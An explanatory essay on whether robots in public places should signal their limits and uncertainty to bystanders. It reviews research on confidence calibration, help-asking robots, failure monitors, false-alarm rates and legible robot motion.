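# Should physical robots signal their limitations and uncertainty to people nearby?

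## What could a robot tell the people around it?

Robots in public places work around people who did not ask for them to be there. A delivery robot passes pedestrians on its way to a customer, a self-driving taxi meets cyclists and people at crossings, and a humanoid in a shop stands among the shoppers. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots behave around one another, have to decide how much a robot should show these people about what it is about to do, what it cannot do, and how sure its software is of what the cameras pick up.

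A delivery robot about 60 centimetres high may stop at a puddle full of leaves because the water reflects the light and its vision software cannot classify what lies ahead. A pedestrian walking up behind it has a second or two to step round it, wait, or say something to it. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) staged this scene on a university campus, with hidden researchers steering the robot.

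Four kinds of message could help that pedestrian. An *identity signal* is a cue that the thing is a machine, that it is driving itself, or that a remote person is controlling it. Yu and colleagues point out that commercial robots that cannot settle a navigation decision still depend on human supervisors in control rooms, whom people on the pavement cannot see. A pedestrian who knew that an operator was already looking at the puddle could walk on without feeling that she should help. An *intent signal* is a cue to what the robot is about to do, such as wait, reverse or swing left round the water. It matters most to a pedestrian who is about to step the same way.

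A *limitation signal* shows what the robot cannot do, either in general (it cannot climb kerbs) or in the task at hand (it cannot get past these leaves). An *uncertainty signal* shows how unsure the robot is at this moment about what it perceives or should do. A robot can have a limitation without being uncertain, or the reverse. For example, a robot that cannot climb stairs may classify a staircase with near-perfect confidence, and a robot that crosses puddles easily may fail to recognise one. The maker can print a general limitation on the shell because it hardly changes from day to day, but uncertainty changes by the second, so only a live reading of the software's state can show it.

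Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing a robot's intentions from its limitations. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people who saw a robot state its limitations rated the situation as much less ambiguous than people who saw control statements (1.87 against 3.52 on average, a gap of more than one standard deviation). Stating intentions had no such effect overall. When the robot stated its intentions but not its limitations, people rated the situation as slightly more ambiguous than with control statements (3.72 against 3.32). Knowing where a robot is headed seems to do little to help people understand why it has stopped. These results are only ratings, though, and people who find a situation clear may still respond to it in the wrong way.

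### Added signals and movement

*Explicit signals* are those designers add to communicate, such as lights, text and speech. *Implicit signals* come from the robot's ordinary movement. The title of *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of pavement robots in crowded streets, is an example of an explicit signal. It covers the robot's errand and what pedestrians should do, but not what the robot might get wrong.

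A robot without a speaker or lights still communicates through its movement. A pedestrian who sees it halt at the puddle could conclude that it has met an obstacle, run out of battery, reached a customer's doorstep or stopped to give way, even if nobody planned the halt as a signal. Designers can also use movement to signal deliberately. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, by Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, cites work that tied a robot's speed to its confidence in its decisions, and lists voice pitch, gesture and light as other channels.

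Three of the six steps in Leusmann and colleagues' loop carry a message from the robot to a person: the software's own uncertainty, the robot's means of expressing it, and the person's ability to understand the expression. The message can fail at any of these steps. Leusmann and colleagues assume that an engineer can read the software's uncertainty directly. That is safe only if the software's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases it gives 90% confidence turn out right.

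*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field for often treating uncertainty and ambiguity as the same thing and mostly overlooking vagueness. It defines uncertainty as incomplete knowledge. For example, a robot told to fetch a toy car from under the table, but unable to see the floor there, has no information about whether the car is there. An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, as "pick up the apple" does when several apples are on the table. A concept is vague when it has no sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly". The robot can move to get a better view of the floor, but it has to ask which apple is meant, and it can't determine by looking how clean the table must be to count as thoroughly cleaned.

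Sun and colleagues also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge or ability, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Uncertainty about the depth of the puddle is epistemic, while uncertainty about which way the pedestrian will step is at least partly aleatoric, so a better camera would not remove it.

All their examples are instructions from a user to a robot, but passers-by don't give the robot instructions. On the pavement, the distinctions apply mostly to the robot's own signals. An amber light that could mean either "stuck" or "keep clear" is ambiguous, and a sticker that reads "take care near this robot" is vague. Either can confuse a pedestrian even when the software has classified everything correctly.

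### The bystander's position

A *bystander* is a person near a robot who is neither its user nor its operator and has had no training with it. Yu and colleagues use the term "incidentally copresent persons" for people who had no prior intention of engaging with the robot, and stress that they have no obligation to do so. A user has usually chosen the robot or works beside it, and can consult a manual and learn from the robot's past failures. A bystander may encounter a given model only once, for a few seconds, while thinking about something else, so any signal meant for bystanders has to be understandable at first sight and without explanation.

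Designers also can't count on passers-by to pay attention to a robot. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) collects earlier field studies in which many people actively ignored a roving rubbish bin when they didn't want it to approach, and roughly half the people in a Japanese mall walked past a humanoid robot unless it spoke and asked them not to. In Estonia, though, some people helped delivery robots that were stuck in the snow. The paper also warns that delivery robots may themselves become obstacles on the pavement. A wheelchair user may not have room to get round the robot at the puddle, as someone on foot could, so knowing when it will move again matters more to her.

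Some bystanders never see the robot at all. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an incident database, describes a collision in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. A delivery robot went onto a crossing against a red light, a bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured. Starship, which operated the robot, said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights. A warning lamp on the robot could at best have alerted the driver, and only if the software had registered some doubt about the traffic signal.

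### Which robots people now meet

Encounters of this kind are becoming more common, perhaps fastest with robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counted 14 cities with a public Waymo service. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so a pedestrian who looks for a face behind the windscreen will often find the car empty.

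Figures for pavement robots are less complete. *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (King, 2026) reports that Starship is moving a fleet of 1,200 from more than 60 university campuses, where students saw the robots daily, into cities, where people are less familiar with them. Its competitor Serve Robotics has over 2,000 across the United States, according to *Serve Robotics与Grubhub合作启动三城机器人配送* (DoNews, 2026), but a language model generated that news item, so it deserves some caution. Avride has added robots in Arlington, Virginia, but declined to tell the local outlet ARLnow how many (*Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift*, 2026).

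Humanoid shipments have grown from a smaller base. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments at more than 13,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research put them at over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, with shops, theme parks and other public venues the main source of growth (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Counts vary between firms. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) reports just over 22,000, while the IDC figures in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) imply more than 24,000.

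Shipment figures also show little about what people see humanoids do. In April, IDC (2026) reported that more than 85% of humanoid deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Many people will therefore first judge a humanoid's abilities from a demonstration, where they can learn little about its limits.

### Trust that fits the robot

The usual goal of signalling is *trust calibration*, which means matching people's trust in a robot to its reliability in a given situation. *Overtrust* means trusting or relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, and *undertrust* means trusting or relying on it less than its reliability warrants. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, note that calibrating trust is often more desirable than maximising it.

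Suppose a pavement robot correctly gives way in 80 of every 100 encounters with pedestrians. A pedestrian can either rely on it and keep walking, or hold back and let it pass.

| Meetings in which she relies on it | Relies, robot gives way | Relies, robot fails | Holds back needlessly | Holds back rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30, at random | 24 | 6 | 56 | 14 |
| 80, at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
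| The 80 in which it works | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose a pedestrian meets a robot 100 times, and it works properly in 80 of those meetings. If she relies on it every time, she overtrusts it and walks in front of it 20 times when it is failing. If she relies on it in only 30 meetings, chosen at random, she undertrusts it and waits needlessly 56 times on average. If she relies on it in 80 randomly chosen meetings, her reliance matches its success rate, but she still walks in front of a failing robot 16 times on average. To do better, she needs to know *which* meetings are the bad ones. The robot could use a limitation signal to tell her that it does badly in the dark, and an uncertainty signal to tell her that it is doing badly now.

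Whether to rely on the robot also depends on the stakes. If *p* is the chance that the robot succeeds, *H* the harm when it fails somebody who relied on it, and *c* the loss from holding back, then holding back is better whenever (1 − *p*) × *H* is greater than *c*. At *p* = 0.8, the harm must be more than five times the loss. A bruised shin is probably more than five times as bad as a two-second delay, so the pedestrian who relies on the robot only 30 times may be acting sensibly. She undertrusts it if she believes that it fails 70 times in 100, but not if she knows the true figure and holds back to avoid injury.

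A questionnaire captures almost none of this, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 comes with no reliability figure to compare it to. If a light raises the average rating from 4 to 5, it does good if people had trusted the robot too little and harm if they had trusted it too much, but the ratings don't show which. According to Wacquez and colleagues, researchers very rarely assess trust from behaviour in real time and instead rely on what people report afterwards. In the puddle study, ten passers-by reported more trust in the robot after they found it stuck. Nobody can tell whether they were right, because researchers were steering the robot and there was no success rate for its vision.

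Wacquez and colleagues go further and doubt that "trust" is the right word. They argue that a robot can disappoint people but not betray them, and that much of what roboticists study looks more like reliance on a tool. The choice of word matters little for bystanders. A pedestrian's safety depends on where she steps, so evidence of calibration has to come from people's behavior, both when the robot works and when it fails.

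### Two cases to test

The case for signalling is that a robot and the people near it have different information. The robot's software may detect that it cannot classify a puddle, while a pedestrian who can see that the way is safe does not know what the problem is. A clear signal could help her decide whether to keep her distance in case the robot moves unpredictably, help it, or pass with confidence. Yu and colleagues describe a delivery robot that hesitated at police tape in September 2022, then drove into a crime scene in front of confused onlookers. A visible signal of uncertainty while it hesitated might have prompted someone to step in. Fairness is another reason to signal, since people who did not choose a risk have some claim to know about it. If these arguments are right, people who receive the signal should protect themselves better when the robot fails and lose little when it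 works.

The case against signalling is that the signals will be useless or harmful. People will tune them out on a street full of blinking machines. If a robot sometimes displays doubt, people will be falsely reassured when it displays none, which is worst when the software is wrong but its confidence is high. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms. If a robot fails in 2 of every 100 encounters, and its warning light comes on in 90% of failures and 10% of successes, about five of every six warnings are false. People can also exploit signals, since anyone who learns which light means "will not move" knows when to block the robot or rob it. Both Yu and colleagues and *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* record the worry that a company gets unpaid labour when its robot prompts strangers to clear its path. On this view, the money would do more good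 if spent on better perception, lower speeds and wider berths, which protect people whether or not they are looking.

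## Does a robot know its own limits well enough to announce them?

An uncertainty signal, such as a warning lamp on the delivery robot in Tallinn, works only if the software can detect that it may be wrong. Engineers have several ways to estimate the software's uncertainty, and since 2025 they have measured how well these work on the newer kinds of robot.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, lists three kinds of incompleteness that robots meet in everyday operation. Evidence is incomplete when something blocks the view or the outcome lies in the future. Knowledge is incomplete when the robot meets an object that was not in its training data. Sensors can also degrade or give conflicting readings. Ambiguous instructions from people are a further source of incompleteness.

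A robot can detect some of its limits. It can work out from geometry which part of the pavement a parked van hides, though not whether a child is standing there. It can also compare its camera and laser scanner data and notice a mismatch. Situations unlike the training data are harder to detect, because a neural network produces an answer whether or not it has learned anything relevant. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) gives the example of a network trained only on outdoor scenes that has to label an indoor image. Its confidence will not necessarily drop. Mohan reports that models are often overconfident in such conditions, and *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) warns of a robot that confidently confuses disinfectant with hairspray.

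One remedy is to measure unfamiliarity separately from the network's own confidence. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, stored numerical summaries of the situations in a robot's training demonstrations and measured how far each new situation lay from them. They evaluated the method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they strongly reworded an instruction, the method flagged the wording as unfamiliar almost without error (AUROC 1.00).

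It did much worse at predicting failure. The new method and its main alternatives scored between 0.54 and 0.61 at telling which attempts at the same task would fail. This was partly because the same robot, starting from the same position, sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Such differences made up 44% of the variation in outcomes once the robot had learned something about every kind of task, and no reading of the starting scene could predict them. The number of training demonstrations for each task, which a maker could print in a manual, predicted the robot's weak tasks about as well as the best live measure did (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.77, respectively).

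### Measuring calibration

A robot's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, it succeeds in a fraction *c* of the cases to which it assigns *c*. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with *expected calibration error*. They group the trials by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented example with 100 deliveries.

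| Average confidence | Deliveries | Successes | Success rate | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 2.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to 10.5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.105. Besides having a low error, a useful signal has to be lower when the robot is going to fail. The pavement robot that gives way in 80 of 100 encounters could display "80%" every time and have an error of zero, but the display would be the same in the 20 encounters where it doesn't give way.

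Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this error in *vision-language-action models*, which now control many experimental robots. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Many of them choose each movement from a fixed list and assign a probability to every entry, so Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen entries and treated the average as the model's confidence. They tested four models on simulated household tasks, with 500 trials in each of 22 combinations of model and task set.

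The error before the first movement ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The highest error came from the model OpenVLA on long tasks, where it succeeded in only 53% of trials. Some models were underconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97% of its trials in one task set but still had an error of 0.162, most of which must come from underconfidence. A warning light based on UniVLA's confidence would signal doubt even though the robot rarely fails at those tasks.

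In most of the tests that tracked confidence through a task, calibration improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. The score reflects the network's confidence in its next movement, so it may stay high after the robot has knocked over a bottle, when a person nearby most needs a warning. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error, from 0.088 to 0.053 for OpenVLA in one task set. But all of these trials were run in simulation, on tasks close to the training data, and real conditions such as a wet street at night are likely to be harder.

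### Robots that ask for help

A robot can use badly calibrated confidence if its designers know how bad the calibration is. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known demonstration, a method called KnowNo. It relies on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The language models it used are now old, but later methods use the same logic.

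In their example, a user tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The method works as follows, with invented probabilities.

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and writes four candidate actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software records the probability it assigns to each.
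3. Before any of this, the researchers have collected 400 example scenes and marked the right action in each. For every scene they compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
4. If they want the right action to be among the robot's options 85% of the time, they sort the 400 scores and take the 341st from the bottom (85% of 401, rounded up). Suppose this score is 0.72. The threshold is then 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.
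5. In the new scene, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.28. These actions are the *prediction set*. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, it is the only option left and the robot acts. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks the user which she means.

The guarantee holds regardless of how good the language model is. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below the 341st at least 85% of the time. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more strictly, because a set of 400 examples may be unrepresentative by chance.) In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo picked a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot picked a correct plan in 62%. With a weaker language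 model, KnowNo asks for help more often. In a test with GPT-3.5 and no physical robot, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but requests for help rose to 86%.

The guarantee has several limits. It assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, so it fails if an object detector misses the metal bowl. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes, which they may not if the robot moves to another city. It covers the choice of action but not the execution, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks although 87% of its plans were right. Finally, the 85% is an average. If four fifths of a robot's encounters happen by day, it can reach 85% by being right in 95% of those and only 45% of the ones at night.

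Later methods fix some of these weaknesses. *LBAP* (2024) adds a check on whether an action is feasible. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers movement as well as planning. It trains a predictor of how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's, and uses the prediction to decide whether the robot acts or asks. But all of these methods assume a helper who knows the task, as KnowNo's user knows which bowl she meant. A passer-by may be able to tell the robot that a puddle is shallow, but she doesn't know its errand and has no duty to answer.

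### Assessing a task before starting it

Asking for help at each step does little good if the robot should not have started the task, so a separate line of research tries to make robots estimate their competence in advance. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, 2024) describes a framework with five factors: how good the likely outcomes are, how well the planning software solves the problem, how accurate the robot's model of the world is, how well the robot's aims match the user's, and how it did on similar tasks in the past. For the outcome factor, an evaluator sets a standard, such as delivery within 20 minutes, and the software uses its planning model to estimate the probability that the robot will meet it.

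Errors in a robot's model carry over into its estimate of its own chances of success. A delivery robot whose map omits roadworks will predict an easy trip. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, acknowledge that people can trust a robot's self-assessment only if it accurately reflects how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, address part of the problem by having the robot compare what it observes on the way with what its model predicted, and estimate its chances again when the two differ. They tested this in a simulated delivery task.

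*Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) starts from the possibility that a model is incompetent in some situations without any internal sign of it. The method first checks whether the robot recognises its surroundings. If it does, the software generalises from earlier experience there. If not, the robot asks a human how competent it is. This is sensible for a robot with an owner, but on the pavement the person who could answer works for the operating company and is somewhere else.

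### Detecting failure while it happens

The most active research is on monitors that track a robot during a task and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. *SAFE* (2025) uses successful and failed attempts to train a small second network, which computes a failure score from the values inside a vision-language-action model just before they become movements. On tasks that were new to the monitor, the better version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation, against 0.54 to 0.62 for measures based on the probabilities of the chosen movements. The internal values evidently contain more information about failure than those probabilities do. *SAFE* also did well on 13 tasks with a real robot arm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) showed that a monitor can learn from successful attempts alone, which helps because nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance.

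A score triggers an alarm only when it crosses a threshold, which engineers can again set using conformal prediction. They run the monitor on successful attempts and choose the threshold so that, for instance, at most 5% of such attempts would ever trigger an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this limit holds only if new attempts are statistically interchangeable with those used to set the threshold.

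Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show in *RESCUE* that a monitor's false-alarm rate can far exceed its target. They set several monitors to target a rate of 5% and then ran them on new simulated attempts. A simple monitor that measures how long the robot arm has gone without moving reached about 7%, and a monitor built in the style of *SAFE* averaged 26.5%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does better by limiting both false alarms and failures that the monitor doesn't detect in time. Its procedure gives no threshold when the monitor can't meet both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits. When it gave a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. An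 older method always gave a threshold, but it met its false-alarm limit in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. Withholding a threshold at least avoids overstating the monitor's reliability, but it would leave the robot with no alarm to show.

Even a correct alarm may come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulated robot's state at many points in each attempt and restarted it from each one to find how late the task could still succeed. With one model, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained any point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it simply carried on. A scripted recovery movement raised this to 34. Every monitor raised most of its alarms after the last such point, at least for a robot that simply carried on. Alarms raised at random were also late in about 73% of cases, so the monitors' lateness may be due as much to attempts going wrong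 early as to bad design. Nobody measured whether the alarms gave a bystander enough time to step aside, which is a different deadline from the one for saving the task.

### One real alarm in 23

These tests flatter the monitors in another way, because the robots in them fail often. Podolinsky and colleagues give the formula for the share of alarms that are real. If *π* is the share of encounters in which failure threatens, *d* the share of these that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of harmless encounters in which it raises a false alarm, then:

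share of real alarms = *π* × *d* ÷ (*π* × *d* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

The researchers guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms are real, depending on the settings. A robot on a public street should fail far less often than a robot arm on a difficult benchmark, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

Suppose that a robot is about to fail in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and that a monitor detects 90% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the rest. In a million encounters, the monitor would detect 900 of the 1,000 cases and raise 19,980 false alarms in the other 999,000 encounters. About 4% of the 20,880 alarms would be real. The next table shows how this share changes with the failure rate and the false alarm rate, for a monitor that detects 90% of failures.

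| Failure threatens in | Real alarms, if 2% of harmless encounters trigger one | Real alarms, if 7% do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 100 encounters | 88% | 68% |
| 2 of 100 encounters | 48% | 21% |
| 1 of 1,000 encounters | 4% | 1% |

The top row is close to the failure rate of one of the simulated robots in *RESCUE*, so a monitor that looks excellent in the laboratory can still raise nearly all false alarms on the street. For the same monitor, the share of alarms that are false rises as the robot fails less often. If the robot failed in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 1 of every 1,100 harmless encounters for half of its alarms to be real. That is many times lower than the false alarm rates that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured.

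A pedestrian should still heed an alarm that is right one time in 23 if a collision is more than 23 times as bad as a short delay, as it surely is with a heavy robot. But people who live with mostly false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

When most alarms are false, operators lose trust, react more slowly and respond less often. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes it to the way engineers design alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. They set thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible, and most alarms are then false. The evidence from driving is less consistent. In an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some warnings were false, and participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.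 Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

All of these people heard the same system repeatedly. Someone who meets a delivery robot once has never heard a false alarm from it, and might jump aside at the first one. Residents of a street that a fleet uses every day are more like the operators, and they have more encounters in which something can go wrong.

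An alarm can also affect people's behaviour when it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes a strand of research that replaces trust with two observable behaviours, compliance and reliance. Compliance concerns how people respond to an alarm, and reliance is the tendency to take the absence of one as a sign that all is well. In the example, when the alarm is silent, the chance of failure falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, but most pedestrians would have walked on at 1 in 1,000 anyway. The monitor still misses 100 failures, and a person who has learned to rely on the alarm may be watching the robot less closely when one of them happens. Only tests with people can show whether a graded display of confidence would lead to better decisions than an alarm.

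### Which limits a robot can announce

Announcing fixed limits avoids most of these difficulties. A maker can establish a robot's payload by loading it, map its blind spots from the position of its sensors, and know that it can't understand speech because it has no software for it. These limits apply in every encounter, so stating them isn't a false alarm even when failures are rare. The statements can go out of date after a software update, and a pedestrian can't learn from them what is wrong at that moment. But they need no calibration, and the result with demonstration counts suggests that a simple fact about training can be as informative as a complex live measure.

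A robot can also detect some momentary limits from its own physical state, such as a low battery or a minute without movement. The monitor in *RESCUE* that counts time without movement detected 88% of one model's failures, on average 133 steps into attempts that lasted 220 steps. This was too late for restarting to save much time, but the delay would matter little to a pedestrian who wants to know why a robot is standing in her way. False alarms would also matter less, since a robot that wrongly announces it is stuck can withdraw the message by driving off.

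A humanoid's ability to stop is a more demanding case. CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes work with Siemens, published in September 2026, on how to stop a humanoid safely. A humanoid collapses if someone cuts its power, so it first has to reach a stable standing position, which may be unsafe if people are close, the floor is slippery or the robot is carrying something. The researchers used simulation to map the conditions in which a safe stop is possible, and built a monitor called PRISM that alerts an operator when the robot may have left those conditions. This limit changes by the second and people nearby have good reason to care about it, but the alert goes only to a trained operator, who can move the robot or dismiss a false alarm.

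The same arrangement suits predictions that a robot is about to make a mistake. Monitors detect many such failures on familiar tasks, but their error rates drift when the surroundings change, and most of their alarms would be false on a robot that rarely fails. An operator can check the camera before acting, and the robot can slow down with little disruption. Neither response helps when the robot confidently misreads a scene. If the software in Tallinn assigned a high probability to a green light and found nothing unfamiliar in the scene, a monitor would have had little evidence of a mistake.

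## Can people read a robot's intentions and inabilities from its movement?

Passers-by draw conclusions from how a robot moves, even if it sends its failure alarms to a remote operator. Roboticists have tried for more than a decade to plan movements that lead people to the right conclusions. Most of their experiments involve robot arms at a table, so applying the results to robots on pavements takes some care.

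### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa's *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) distinguished two properties of movement that roboticists had often treated as one. Movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently before the movement ends.

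Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. The predictable path is a straight line, but for most of its length it hardly differs from a straight line to the left-hand bottle, so an observer can't tell until late which bottle the robot will grasp. If the hand first swings out to the right, the motion is less predictable but more legible, because the observer can tell much sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting, which people scrawl in a diary but write carefully when someone else has to read it. A bystander rarely knows a robot's task, so she mostly needs its motion to be legible.

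### The observer model

Dragan and Srinivasa start from a finding in psychology that people expect others, including robots, to pursue goals efficiently. Their model gives every path a cost, for example half the squared speed added up over the movement, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed. The probability that the observer assigns to a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Bayes' rule then gives her probability for each goal, partway through the movement:

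P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − cheapest remaining cost + cheapest cost from the start) × prior

The prior is her probability for the goal before the robot moves. The exponent is minus the size of the detour, the extra cost of reaching that goal by the path so far instead of going there directly. In an invented example, going directly from the start to either bottle has a cost of 10, and both bottles are equally likely beforehand.

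| | Direct path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 4 | 4 |
| Cheapest remaining cost to the right bottle (the true goal) | 6 | 6.5 |
| Cheapest remaining cost to the left bottle | 6.8 | 8 |
| Detour if the goal is the right bottle | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detour if the goal is the left bottle | 0.8 | 2 |
| exp(−detour), right bottle | 1 | 0.61 |
| exp(−detour), left bottle | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the right bottle | 0.69 | 0.82 |

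The bowed path is a worse route to either bottle, but it is much worse for the left one, so the observer can be surer of the goal. The bowed path is also less predictable, because by the same numbers she would have found it only 61% as likely as the direct one if she had known the goal.

The *legibility score* is the average probability that the observer assigns to the true goal over the whole movement, with earlier moments weighted more heavily, for example by the time remaining. Suppose a reach takes four seconds and the observer's probability for the right-hand bottle is measured at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. On the direct path it is 0.50, 0.58, 0.69 and 0.85, and on the bowed path it is 0.50, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.93. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores are about 0.60 and 0.67. To plan a legible movement, the software starts with the straight path and changes it in small steps that raise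 the score. These steps produce the swing to the right without an explicit rule for exaggeration.

The formula also sets no limit on exaggeration. If the hand swings so far out that the remaining cost is 12 to the right bottle and 16 to the left, the formula gives the right bottle a probability of 0.98, even if the whole path costs twice as much as a direct reach. By then, a real observer would suspect a malfunction or a third goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's total cost, and choose the cap by testing paths on people.

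Other features of the model make it harder to use on a pavement. The observer has to know the robot's possible goals, and a pedestrian seldom knows whether a delivery robot is heading for a doorway, the kerb or the next street. When three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because any swing would suggest one of the others. Similarly, a robot that intends to go straight between two pedestrians can't make this clearer by exaggerating its path. Exaggeration also takes up space. In a simulated scene with an obstacle, the legible path went closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, which would be unlikely to reassure a person standing there.

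### What observers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and predictable paths in an online study of 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewards early correct answers, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, where random guessing would give 2.5. The type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

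The remaining participants imagined the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. To find out why, the researchers asked five people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach. All five gave different answers, so no single path a planner chose could match them all. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another that the robot would move one joint at a time, and another that it would grasp the bottle from above.

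A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cap on exaggeration. Legibility rose as the cap increased from zero and peaked at a moderate cap. The type of path accounted for about 20% of the variation. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, those who watched the most exaggerated path were less confident and less often right than those who watched the moderate one. They were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal, an answer that most experiments of this kind don't offer.

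Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* that legible motion made physical collaboration more fluent than predictable motion did, and that purely functional motion could harm coordination. Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions, without regard to how it looks. Many planners produce it by random sampling, so the path can differ each time the robot does the same task. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that changing from functional to predictable motion helped more than changing from predictable to legible motion. This suggests that makers of pavement robots should remove erratic movement before adding expressive movement.

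### The observer's viewpoint

The swing to the right works for someone who sits opposite the robot or looks down on the table. Someone at the side can barely see it, because the arm is moving towards or away from them. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, deal with this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees and computing the costs there. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner exaggerates the arm's movement upwards. The resulting path is less legible from above.

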